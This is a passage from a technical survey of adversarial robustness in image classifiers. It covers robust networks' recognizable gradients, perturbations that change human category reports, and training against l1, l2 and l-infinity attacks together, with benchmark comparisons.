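A budget of 30 hardly restricts a CIFAR-10 image, since a perturbation of 27.7 is enough to turn any such image uniform grey. The training budget did not need careful tuning, since Santurkar and colleagues report almost the same results from a CIFAR-10 classifier trained at 1.0 instead of 0.5.

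Santurkar and colleagues measured the quality of their ImageNet pictures with two scores, which ranked them differently against those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier labels the pictures with confidence. Their pictures scored 259, BigGAN's scored 233, and real photographs scored 332. But Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which can also raise the separate classifier's confidence. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower values are better. BigGAN scored 7.4 and the robust classifier 36.0. The second comparison is more believable, so the robust classifier was a much weaker generator than BigGAN, though it had not been trained to generate pictures and classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

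The same gradient steps can perform other tasks with a different starting image or an added penalty. Santurkar and colleagues filled in missing patches by raising the score of the correct class while penalizing changes outside the patch. They sharpened small images by starting from an enlarged copy and keeping the result close to it. The sharpened images looked crisper than those from bicubic interpolation, a standard enlargement method, but were only slightly closer to the originals, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 decibels compared with 21.30.

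They also turned horses into zebras using an l2-robust classifier trained on only those two classes. The same method failed with an l-infinity-robust classifier, which seemed to associate horses with blue sky. They attribute the failure to the simplicity of the task, which a classifier can partly solve from the background. But the l2-robust classifier was trained on the same task, so the choice of norm may also have contributed.

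Later methods use gradients from robust classifiers to assist dedicated image generators. A diffusion model can follow a classifier's gradient towards a chosen class as it removes noise. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better pictures when that classifier is adversarially trained. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses such a classifier's gradients to correct the intermediate steps of another type of generator.

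### Matching one image's activations with another

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) define a network's representation of an image as the activations in the layer just before the class scores. They changed one photograph until its representation was close to that of a second, as Ilyas and colleagues did to build their robust training set.

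With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the first photograph even though its representation nearly matched the second's, whereas with an l2-robust network it looked like the second photograph. The l2-robust network's result also looked like the second photograph when the starting image was random noise and when the second photograph came from a class not in the training data.

They then limited the length of the perturbation. In the ordinary network, a short perturbation was enough to match the representations. In the robust network, the representations stayed far apart until the limit was much larger than the training budget. This result shows that adversarial training affects a network's behaviour well outside the training budget, even though it only penalizes errors within it.

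Single activations also became easier to interpret. When Engstrom and colleagues maximized one activation of a robust network, the same recognizable pattern appeared regardless of the starting image, and it was also visible in the test photographs where that activation was highest. Santurkar and colleagues used this technique to paint chosen features, such as grass or sky, onto selected parts of an image.

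In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) try to explain a classifier's decision by finding the smallest meaningful change to an image that would alter that decision. If l2 distance between pixels defines "smallest", the search can return an adversarial example that explains nothing to a person. They instead measure distance by adding up squared l2 distances between activations in several layers of a robust network, then use an image generator to find a path of gradual changes that is short by this measure.

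### Why the gradients are recognizable

In 2019, Simran Kaur, Jeremy Cohen and Zachary Lipton reported that classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing have recognizable gradients, as adversarially trained classifiers do. The gradient of a smoothed class score at an image equals the average of the base network's gradients over noisy copies of that image. Averaging cancels the parts that vary randomly from copy to copy and keeps the parts that most copies share. Training the base network on noisy images could also have a separate effect.

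*MAGIC* (2022), another paper on image synthesis with a robust classifier, notes two explanations from earlier work, that adversarial training makes a network learn higher-level features and that it keeps the gradients close to the image manifold. The image manifold is the set of realistic images, which many researchers picture as a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel settings. A small move along the surface turns one realistic picture into another, while a move away from it adds something like static.

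Suraj Srinivas, Sebastian Bordt and Himabindu Lakkaraju developed the second idea in 2023, proposing that gradients become recognizable when a classifier is more robust to changes that leave the manifold than to changes along it. Suppose the gradient in an ordinary network has a part of length 1 along the manifold and a part of length 10 perpendicular to it. A step of length 40 along the gradient moves the image only 4 along the manifold and 39.8 away from it. If training reduces the perpendicular part to 0.5, a step of the same length moves the image 35.8 along the manifold and 17.9 away from it, so more of the change is realistic.

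This account also explains why smoothing has a similar effect. Gaussian noise is equally strong in all d dimensions, so if the manifold has m dimensions, only about m/d of the noise's squared length lies along it. Training on noisy images therefore mainly makes a network less sensitive to changes that leave the manifold. Adversarial training at a moderate l2 budget should do the same, because real images vary so little in directions off the manifold that even a short perturbation is large by comparison. A very large budget would also reduce the network's response to realistic changes, so on this account an intermediate budget should work best.

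The theory is hard to test mainly because nobody can observe the manifold of natural photographs directly. Researchers have to estimate it with an image generator or a similar model, so any test depends on that estimate.

### Whether robust networks learn the same representation

In 2022, Haydn Jones and coauthors proposed that if robustness forces networks to use the features that people recognize, different robust networks might end up with similar representations. They based this on a comparison of robust convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

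Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the claim with more datasets and similarity measures. They used networks with different architectures, trained at l2 budgets from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it, and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. They compared only networks with the same budget and training data.

On ImageNet, the networks' representations became more similar as the training budget grew. All four similarity measures showed this trend, including one that compares only an image's ten nearest neighbours in each network. On CIFAR-10 and the 100-class subset, only the nearest-neighbour measure showed a significant trend. The convergence that Jones and coauthors found is therefore real but depends on the dataset.

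Even on ImageNet, pairs of networks predicted the same class for fewer ordinary test images as the training budget grew. Lower accuracy probably explains part of this, since robust networks make more errors and two networks can be wrong in different ways. Klabunde and colleagues note that agreement was well below the maximum possible given the difference in accuracy between two networks. But that maximum is high for any two networks with similar accuracy, even if both are often wrong, so the comparison does not rule out this explanation.

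Predictions did converge on images built to match one network's representation of a target photograph, as Engstrom and colleagues had done. Klabunde and colleagues showed these images to both networks in a pair, and agreement rose with the training budget. An image built with an ordinary network still looks like its starting photograph, and the pattern that changes that network's representation may have no effect on another network. If the network is robust, the image contains visible parts of the target photograph, which other robust networks can also use.

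To find out why similar representations led to different predictions, researchers replaced the final layer of each ImageNet network trained at a budget of 3 with a new one trained on the same representations. The new layers were less accurate than the originals, but their predictions matched each other more often than those of the original robust networks or of ordinary networks. The exceptions were pairs that included a ResNet18, whose new layer performed poorly. Much of the disagreement between the robust networks therefore comes from how the last layer uses the representation.

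### Images that change what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested directly whether perturbations made with robust networks change what people see. They used four kinds of ResNet50 as "guides" to design the perturbations, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The images were 224 by 224 pixels, and the nine categories were those of Restricted ImageNet: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

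The researchers recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each trial, a person saw one image for 200 milliseconds, a grey screen for another 200, and then nine category buttons in random positions, with no time limit for answering. Each session also included simple trials with a blue circle or triangle, which the researchers used to estimate how often each person answered at random and to correct the results for it.

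They concentrated on perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognize a photograph with random noise of length 30 added. But this tolerance of noise is weak evidence about chosen perturbations, because random noise of length 30 typically moves an image only about 0.08 towards a flat decision boundary, by the √d rule.

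A perturbation of length 30, ten times the usual training budget of 3, is visible. Spread evenly, it changes every colour value by about 20/255. It can instead change 15% of the values by 51/255 each, which is enough to draw faint shapes on a photograph.

In the first experiment, the guide pushed each image away from its original class without aiming for any other. When the guide was trained at 3 and the perturbations had length 30, about 90% of people's reports no longer named the original category. Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people at any length up to 30. The guides trained at 1 and 10 were both less effective than the one trained at 3. This fits the prediction that an intermediate training budget works best, although three budgets are too few to locate the optimum.

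The results barely changed as viewing time varied from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect does not depend on people seeing the images only very briefly.

In the second experiment, the guide aimed for a particular category. With guides trained at 3 or 10 and a budget of 30, people chose the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine options. Gaziv and colleagues included two controls at the same budget:

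- Perturbations from the ordinary network did not make people choose the target category more often. A large budget and a target class are therefore not enough without a robust guide.
- Blending in a real photograph of the target category also left reports at the baseline level. A budget of 30 covers less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, so the blend still looked mostly like the original. The robust guide used the same budget much more efficiently.

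The method also worked on images from outside the guide's training data. Success rates were 51% for images of the same nine categories from other sources, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. The rate for noise may be higher because noise contains no original object for people to recognise instead of the new one. For some categories, though, the images made from noise looked unconvincing. Gaziv and colleagues could also target animals outside the nine categories by moving an image's representation towards the average representation of 60 example photographs. When they targeted two categories at once, people's answers often split between the two, but targeting three was much harder.

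An attack on the guide uses the guide's own gradients, but nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system. To make the comparison fair, the study compared people with a second network that had the same architecture and training budget but a different random initialization. Changing the same share of answers took a perturbation about twice as large for people as for this second network. The gap was far larger for ordinary networks, whose perturbations transferred to other ordinary networks but hardly affected people.

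Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes between categories "wormholes" in human perception. They do not claim that every image has a route to every category, or that robust networks find all the routes. A person who reports "cat" is not necessarily wrong, because the perturbation may have made the image look enough like a cat for that answer to be reasonable. The experiment measures changes in reports but does not establish the correct label for the altered image, and that label matters when an l2 bound serves as a threat model.

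The norm used to train the guide mattered more than the norm used to limit the perturbation. Perturbations with l-infinity and l2 limits looked similar in their effects, though the l2 images looked slightly cleaner. Guides trained against l-infinity perturbations were significantly less effective than l2-trained guides at steering images towards a chosen category.

### Effects on neurons

The experiment was partly inspired by recordings from the ventral stream, the brain areas primates use to recognize objects. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared units in the deep layers of robust networks with neurons at the corresponding stage of the ventral stream. According to Gaziv and colleagues, the two were about equally sensitive to perturbations. The robust networks also predicted directions in which very small perturbations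 strongly affected the neurons, which had previously seemed stable.

Later studies used such networks to control neurons. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended the approach to groups of neurons, and the effects of their optimized images carried over to the visual cortex of non-human primates. In 2026, Jacob Prince and coauthors reported that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neurons than non-robust ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) examines the directions in which small changes to an image affect a neural response, and reports a match with the brain for adversarially trained models but not for standard ones. These studies make it unlikely that the behavioural result merely reflects how people choose among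 nine buttons.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

None of these experiments shows that robust networks and people divide images into categories the same way. Gaziv and colleagues chose images that had crossed a network's decision boundary and found that many had also changed category for people. Networks and people could still disagree about many other images.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such disagreements among four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. They wanted images that one classifier put in class A and another in class B. They searched over the inputs to BigGAN rather than perturbing photographs, so every candidate was an image the generator could produce. The search needed only the classifiers' outputs, not their gradients.

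They used eight classes, including golden retriever, lion, race car and container ship. The four classifiers form six pairs, and the eight classes form 56 ordered pairs. Three images for each combination of classifier pair and class pair made 1,008 images. Sixty participants each judged 168 images, so every image got ten judgments. For each image, participants chose between the two classes and rated their confidence.

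| Predictor of a participant's choice | Images | Share of choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Those designed to make it disagree with another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Those made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | All | 60.7–73.2%, with a mean of 67.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | Those designed for each classifier | 85.0–86.8% |
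| One other person | All | 81.3% |

The design forces the figures in the first row to average 50%, so they don't show that people were guessing. The two classifiers targeted by an image give opposite answers, so each person's choice must match exactly one of them. The four classifiers could still have scored very differently. When Reznik and colleagues simulated choices that followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier predicted 85.5–87.9% of choices, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. The real scores were about equal, so none of the four is clearly closer to people's choices than the others.

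The same applies to the images that all ten people put in the same class. The four classifiers' scores on these images ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%, again centred on 50% by design. These cases do rule out the possibility that the images were just too ambiguous to classify.

The 17 other classifiers give better evidence of a general gap, because the researchers did not use them to make or select the images. On average they matched an individual person 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less often than another person did. They matched one another only 67.2% of the time. The selection of images still affects these figures. On every image where people had a clear preference, at least one of two leading robust classifiers disagreed with most people, and other robust classifiers may share the same weaknesses. Agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be higher.

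Reznik and colleagues also compared the strength of each classifier's preference with people's confidence. They found a weak positive relationship for the two convolutional networks but no significant one for the two transformers. Among the 17 other classifiers, those with higher clean or robust accuracy did not agree significantly better with people.

This is consistent with Gaziv and colleagues' results, because the two studies test different claims. Reznik and colleagues' four main classifiers were adversarially trained against l-infinity perturbations with a budget of 4/255, and the other 17 came from RobustBench's ranking for the same threat model. Gaziv and colleagues' main results come from l2-trained networks, and their l-infinity-trained guides were less effective. They also started mostly from photographs and changed them by a limited amount, whereas Reznik and colleagues used generated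 images that need not resemble any photograph at the pixel level. Adversarial training does not directly constrain a classifier's predictions on images far from the photographs it was trained on.

Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that falls between the two. In 2020, Tal Golan and coauthors changed pixels directly to make images on which two MNIST or CIFAR-10 classifiers disagreed. People tended to agree with the robust classifier when only one was robust, but when both were, the images were often unrecognizable. The later study used a generator partly for this reason, since a person's choice between two classes means little if the image shows neither.

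Researchers could separate the effect of the norm from the effect of the images by repeating the 2026 experiment with l2-trained classifiers. If agreement with people rose towards 81%, the l-infinity training would account for much of the gap. If it stayed near 67%, robust classifiers would differ from people on such images whether they were trained with l2 or l-infinity.

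## Training against one norm and attacking with another

A classifier trained against attacks in one norm usually gains some robustness in other norms, but the amount varies widely. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained separate ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity (budget 8/255), l2 (0.5) and l1 (12) perturbations, then attacked each network in all three norms. Union accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under all three attacks. All figures are percentages.

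| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| l2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| l1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

Under l2 attack, the l-infinity-trained network is only 9 points behind the l2-trained one, while under l-infinity attack the l2-trained network is 21 points behind. Robustness transfers least between l1 and l-infinity, whose balls differ most in shape.

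On ImageNet, how well robustness carries over between l2 and l-infinity depends on the network. With budgets of 4/255 in l-infinity and 2 in l2, a ResNet-50 trained against l-infinity attacks had 29.8% robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks and 17.7% against l2 attacks. A ResNet-50 trained against l2 attacks had 40.5% against l2 attacks and 25.0% against l-infinity attacks, so l2 training carried over better for this network. But two transformers trained against l-infinity attacks reached 40.1% and 45.3% against l2 attacks, about as much as the l2-trained ResNet-50.

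### The concentric spheres in l-infinity

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argued that some loss of robustness is unavoidable because each norm has its own best decision boundary. They take the best boundary for a norm to be the points equally far, in that norm, from the two nearest classes. For concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, as in Gilmer and colleagues' experiment, the best l2 boundary is a sphere of radius 1.15, 0.15 from each.

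The l-infinity boundary comes much closer to the inner sphere in places. To find one of its points, start where the inner sphere meets a coordinate axis. Place a small cube just outside, with the middle of one face touching the sphere at that point, and enlarge it until its outer corners reach the outer sphere. The cube's centre is then equally far from both spheres in l-infinity. If the cube has half-width Δ, each outer corner has one coordinate equal to 1 + 2Δ and d − 1 coordinates of size Δ, so

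(1 + 2Δ)² + (d − 1)Δ² = 1.3²

Δ is 0.033 in 500 dimensions and 0.014 in 3,072. The centre lies directly outward along the axis, so Δ is also its l2 distance from the inner sphere. For large d, Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, while the best l2 boundary stays 0.15 away. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks on the spheres with an l-infinity method, and l2 attacks succeeded at shorter distances as the dimension grew.

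Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used the theorem to defend the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained against l-infinity attacks. Lukas Schott and coauthors had found that this network kept only 35% accuracy under l2 attacks, and said that it "overfits" to the l-infinity norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the network had learned exactly what it was trained to do. They added that Schott's own networks make a similar trade-off. One had 80% accuracy under l2 attacks and 8% under l-infinity attacks, while another had 39% under l2 and 77% under l-infinity.

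The example of the spheres does not establish Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's conclusion that no single boundary can be optimal in every norm. They measure a boundary's robustness by its smallest distance from any data point. In l-infinity, the spheres are closest along the diagonals, where all coordinates have the same size, and the gap there is 0.3/√d. No boundary can therefore stay more than 0.15/√d from both spheres. The sphere of radius 1.15 stays that far from both, since an l-infinity distance is never smaller than the l2 distance divided by √d, so by their measure it is optimal in both l2 and l-infinity. The theorem does show that a boundary can be optimal in l-infinity and still be poor in l2, so l-infinity training may not find the one that is good in both.

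### Perturbations that exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) describe a stronger conflict in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, using a model from Tsipras and colleagues. They call two types of perturbation mutually exclusive if no classifier can do better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over both attacks.

In the model, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and d weak features have means of 3/√d times the label. (The theorem allows other values of both constants.) An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 6/√d can reverse the weak features' means, and an l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature.

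Examples labelled +1 have the same distribution after the l-infinity attack as examples labelled −1 have after the l1 attack. In both groups, the strong feature is +1 in 95% of examples and the weak features have a mean of −3/√d. Because the groups have opposite labels, a classifier that gets 90% of one group right gets 90% of the other wrong. The same argument works with the labels swapped, so average accuracy over the two attacks cannot exceed 50%.

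Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other pairs of dual norms, meaning l_p and l_q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, as long as p is below 2. This leaves out l2, which is its own dual. But the argument above applies unchanged to an l2 attacker with a budget of 2, because a change of 2 to a single feature has the same length in l1 and l2. The conflict with l-infinity is less extreme for l2 than for l1. When d is large, a classifier that adds up the weak features keeps over 99% accuracy against the l1 attacker, but only 84% against the l2 attacker.

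Their other theorem pairs l-infinity perturbations with small rotations and translations, which let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores all those positions is safe from that attack, but it depends on weak features, which an l-infinity attacker can reverse. The average error over the two attacks is at least one half minus a term of order 1/√N.

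### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh then looked for the same conflicts in trained networks. On MNIST, they used budgets of 0.3 in l-infinity, 2 in l2 and 10 in l1. The last row of the table is for a network trained on whichever of the three attacks raised the loss most for each image.

| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 99.1 | 91.1 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
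| l2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 0.4 |
| l1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| All three | 97.2 | 71.7 | 56.0 | 62.6 | 52.4 |

Almost no robustness transfers between l2 and l-infinity here. If robustness to one attack did not conflict with robustness to another, one network could match the best figure in each column, and its union accuracy could be as high as 71.8%, but the network trained on all three attacks reached 52.4%.

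Part of the shortfall comes from how these networks resist l-infinity attacks. Their first layer learns to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and an l-infinity attacker cannot raise them above that threshold. An l2 attacker can raise a few pixels far above it, but a gradient-based attack has trouble finding which ones to raise, because the gradient for a pixel below the threshold is zero. Researchers call this gradient masking. Attacks that use only the network's predictions succeed because they do not need the gradient. The network trained on all three norms had the same weakness, since its training used gradient-based attacks that missed these perturbations.

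On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh tested l-infinity with a budget of 4/255 and l1 with a budget of 2,000/255 (about 7.8), but not l2. The l-infinity-trained network had 71.0% robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks and 16.4% against l1 attacks, while the l1-trained network had 66.2% against l1 attacks and 53.4% against l-infinity attacks. Training on both gave a union accuracy of 61.1%, about five points below the 66.2% possible without a conflict between the norms. This conflict is much milder than the one in the Gaussian model.

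An attacker can also mix perturbation types within one image, for example by using half of each budget. For a linear classifier, mixing two l_p perturbations gives no advantage over using the better one alone. On the CIFAR-10 network, mixing gave a small advantage, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Combining l-infinity noise with rotations and translations had a larger effect, lowering the accuracy of a network trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%.

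### Training on several norms at once

Training against a union of balls requires an attack that searches all of them. Tramèr and Boneh's MAX method runs a separate attack in each norm and trains on the result with the highest loss, while their AVG method trains on all the results. Maini and colleagues argued that separate attacks are too narrow, because each one leaves out the perturbations that the other norms allow. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), updates a single perturbation. At every step it tries an l-infinity, an l2 and an l1 update, projects each result into the matching ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss. All three updates use the same gradient, so MSD takes less compute than MAX.

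On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD and at most 40.6% for the simpler methods. On MNIST the figures were 58.4% and 42.1%. The MNIST gap is hard to interpret because Tramèr and Boneh had obtained 52.4% from MAX with the same budgets.

Croce and Hein compared the methods on a ResNet-18. SAT picks one norm at random for each batch of images. E-AT, their own method, also runs one attack per batch but never uses l2. The times are for fine-tuning a network on one GPU setup, where an epoch of plain l-infinity training took 151 seconds.

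| Method | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 306 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 479 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 161 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 160 |

MSD's only advantage over MAX in this comparison is speed. The best network trained on a single norm had a union accuracy of 22.1%, and all five methods roughly double that. The best union accuracy is only four points below the l-infinity-trained network's accuracy against l-infinity attacks, so adding robustness to l2 and l1 reduces accuracy less than one might expect from the single-norm results.

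### Why l1 and l-infinity can be enough

E-AT can leave out l2 because robustness in the other two norms already implies some robustness in l2. A perturbation outside both balls must have at least one entry larger than ε∞, the l-infinity budget, and its entries must have absolute values that add up to more than ε₁, the l1 budget. The shortest way to do this puts ε∞ on one entry and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Its l2 norm is

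√( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1) )

A CIFAR-10 classifier that is robust to l∞ perturbations up to 8/255 and l1 perturbations up to 12 is also robust to every l2 perturbation shorter than 0.22, which is less than half the usual l2 budget.

A linear classifier does better. The distance to its flat boundary is |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of w, which is ‖w‖₂ for l2, ‖w‖∞ for l1 and ‖w‖₁ for l-infinity. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞,

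l2 distance ≥ √( l1 distance × l-infinity distance )

With distances of 12 and 8/255, this gives 0.614, which is above the l2 budget of 0.5. Croce and Hein report 0.618, but their exact formula also gives 0.614. If a linear classifier's prediction is constant on both balls, it is also constant on every weighted average of their points, and these averages fill the space between the two balls.

Neural networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein tested whether the linear formula still holds for them. They fine-tuned an l-infinity-robust ResNet-18 with several pairs of budgets, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. Every pair had the same product, so the linear formula predicts equal l2 robustness, whereas the guarantee that doesn't assume linearity ranges from 0.13 to 0.44 across the pairs. Measured l2 robustness was similar for all of them, which matches the linear formula.

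E-AT chooses the norm for each batch with probability proportional to the network's current error rate under that attack, which makes it a quick way to improve an existing network's robustness. Croce and Hein used it to fine-tune a large CIFAR-10 network for three epochs. Robust accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3% in l-infinity, but rose from 66.9% to 78.2% in l2 and from 8.1% to 58.3% in l1, with a final union accuracy of 51.2%. The l2 gain came without any l2 attacks in the fine-tuning, and left the network less than four points behind one of the same architecture trained specifically for l2. On ImageNet, with an l2 budget of 2, a single epoch raised the union accuracy of an l-infinity-trained transformer from 2.7% to 26.7%.

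### Multi-norm results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have improved union accuracy by a few points at a time. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialized subnetworks and varies how it uses them from image to image. On CIFAR-100 it reports a union accuracy of 18.23%, compared with 15.86% for ERMC, another multi-norm method, and 15.21% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures are 39.65%, 37.52% and 35.84%, respectively.

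*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to an earlier multi-norm method, and claims the best union accuracy so far for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It uses two sets of l-infinity, l2 and l1 budgets: (2/255, 0.5, 12) and (8/255, 1.5, 12). Croce and Hein got their 51.2% with a different set of budgets and a far larger network, so the results can't be compared directly to measure progress since 2021. Some work still trains only on the two extreme norms. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, trains its ImageNet networks on l-infinity and l1 attacks together.

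Conflicts increase with more types of attack. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) starts from an l-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 network and measures how training against each of 21 attacks changes robustness to the others. The changes summed to −0.355, so the losses slightly outweighed the gains. Training against l_p attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which alter an image's content or overall appearance, but training against most semantic attacks reduced l_p robustness.

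### What the leaderboard figures compare

Most published robustness figures still concern one norm at a time. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks classifiers separately for l2 and l-infinity, and runs AutoAttack on all of them so that the results do not depend on each defender's choice of attack. In late 2020, its CIFAR-10 l-infinity list included four published defences with robust accuracy below 2%. Attacks designed for a particular defence can be stronger than AutoAttack, but they take a lot of work and nobody can standardize them, so the leaderboard restricts which kinds of classifier it accepts.

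A classifier that ranks high in one norm can be weak in another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten l-infinity classifiers from the leaderboard against attacks in several norms. Their worst-case accuracy across norms averaged 23.5 points below their l-infinity accuracy, and l1 attacks were consistently the most damaging.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench with that of ordinarily trained networks. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy relative to an ordinarily trained network with the same or a similar architecture.

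| Dataset and budget | Classifiers | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 |

About half of the architecture matches are approximate. When Bunzel used only exact matches, the losses on CIFAR-10 were 7.92 points for l-infinity and 4.04 for l2, so the approximation makes little difference there.

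These figures do not show that l2 robustness is easier to achieve than l-infinity robustness, because the comparison depends on the budgets. Bunzel describes the l2 budget of 0.5 as the weaker threat, and Croce and Hein's three single-norm ResNet-18s all did better against it than against l-infinity at 8/255. But neither of these two CIFAR-10 balls contains the other, so we cannot assume that either is the harder test for every classifier. An l2 ball of radius 1.74 contains the whole l-infinity cube, so at that budget no classifier could have higher robust accuracy against l2 attacks than against l-infinity attacks at 8/255. The two lists also contain different classifiers, so their averages depend on which ones researchers submitted.

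The top l2 entry in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison is a WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. It has 95.51% clean accuracy and 87.28% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. The best l2 robust accuracy on the leaderboard in late 2020 was 80.53%. The MeanSparse network's clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of the ordinary network Bunzel matched it with, but the match is approximate, and the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50%.

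### The l2 length of l-infinity attacks

Two attacks with the same l-infinity budget can produce perturbations of very different l2 length, and the longer ones tend to transfer better to other networks. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, studied this on ImageNet with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. PGD typically changed colour values by a root-mean-square average of about 7/255, because the gradient is large for a few values and small for most. Versions of PGD with momentum, which carry part of each step over to the next, reached about 12/255. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every value by the full 16/255. For a 224 by 224 image, the l2 norms of these perturbations are about 11, 18 and 24.

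Chen and colleagues attacked four networks with seven optimization algorithms and tested the resulting adversarial examples on nine other networks. They ran each algorithm until the attacked network's loss reached the same level. The algorithms that produced perturbations with larger l2 norms generally fooled more of the other networks. When they added a term rewarding a larger l2 norm to the objective, transfer improved in every case. When they instead stopped every attack at a root-mean-square change of 15/255, nearly all the algorithms transferred about equally well.

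The experiment with added length gives the best evidence that length itself matters, since it changes the length while keeping the algorithm and the final loss fixed. Stopping at 15/255 is a less demanding test than it appears because the maximum is 16/255, so most values must already be near the limit and the algorithms can differ little except in the signs of the changes. A comparison at 7/255 would show more clearly whether some algorithms find better directions. Either way, a paper claiming that a new l-infinity attack transfers better should also report the attack's l2 length, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

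### Norms between l1 and l2

Attacks can also use values of p other than 1, 2 and infinity. For p between 1 and 2, the l_p ball has a shape between the l1 diamond and the round l2 ball. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, 2026) runs attacks throughout this range on nine architectures and four datasets, and recommends p between 1.3 and 1.5.

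Their criterion combines sparsity (most of the change falls on few values) with smoothness (neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts). For each p, they chose the budget that cut a network's accuracy to a third of its clean value, so that all the attacks were equally effective. They then computed two measures of sparsity and three of smoothness, rescaled each to between 0 and 1, and selected the p with the highest minimum score across the five. The selected p was close to 1.3 for convolutional networks and between 1.4 and 1.5 for most transformers.

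This criterion favours intermediate values of p almost by design, because sparsity generally falls and smoothness generally rises as p increases from 1 to 2. The paper's smoothness measures also give perturbations higher scores simply for being weaker, so they do not measure shape alone. Eilers and colleagues did not test p above 2 or ask people which perturbations they noticed. The study supports choosing p near 1.4 for attacks that should be both sparse and smooth, but it does not show that training at that p would make a classifier more robust.

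## Whether an l2 bound describes real attacks on images

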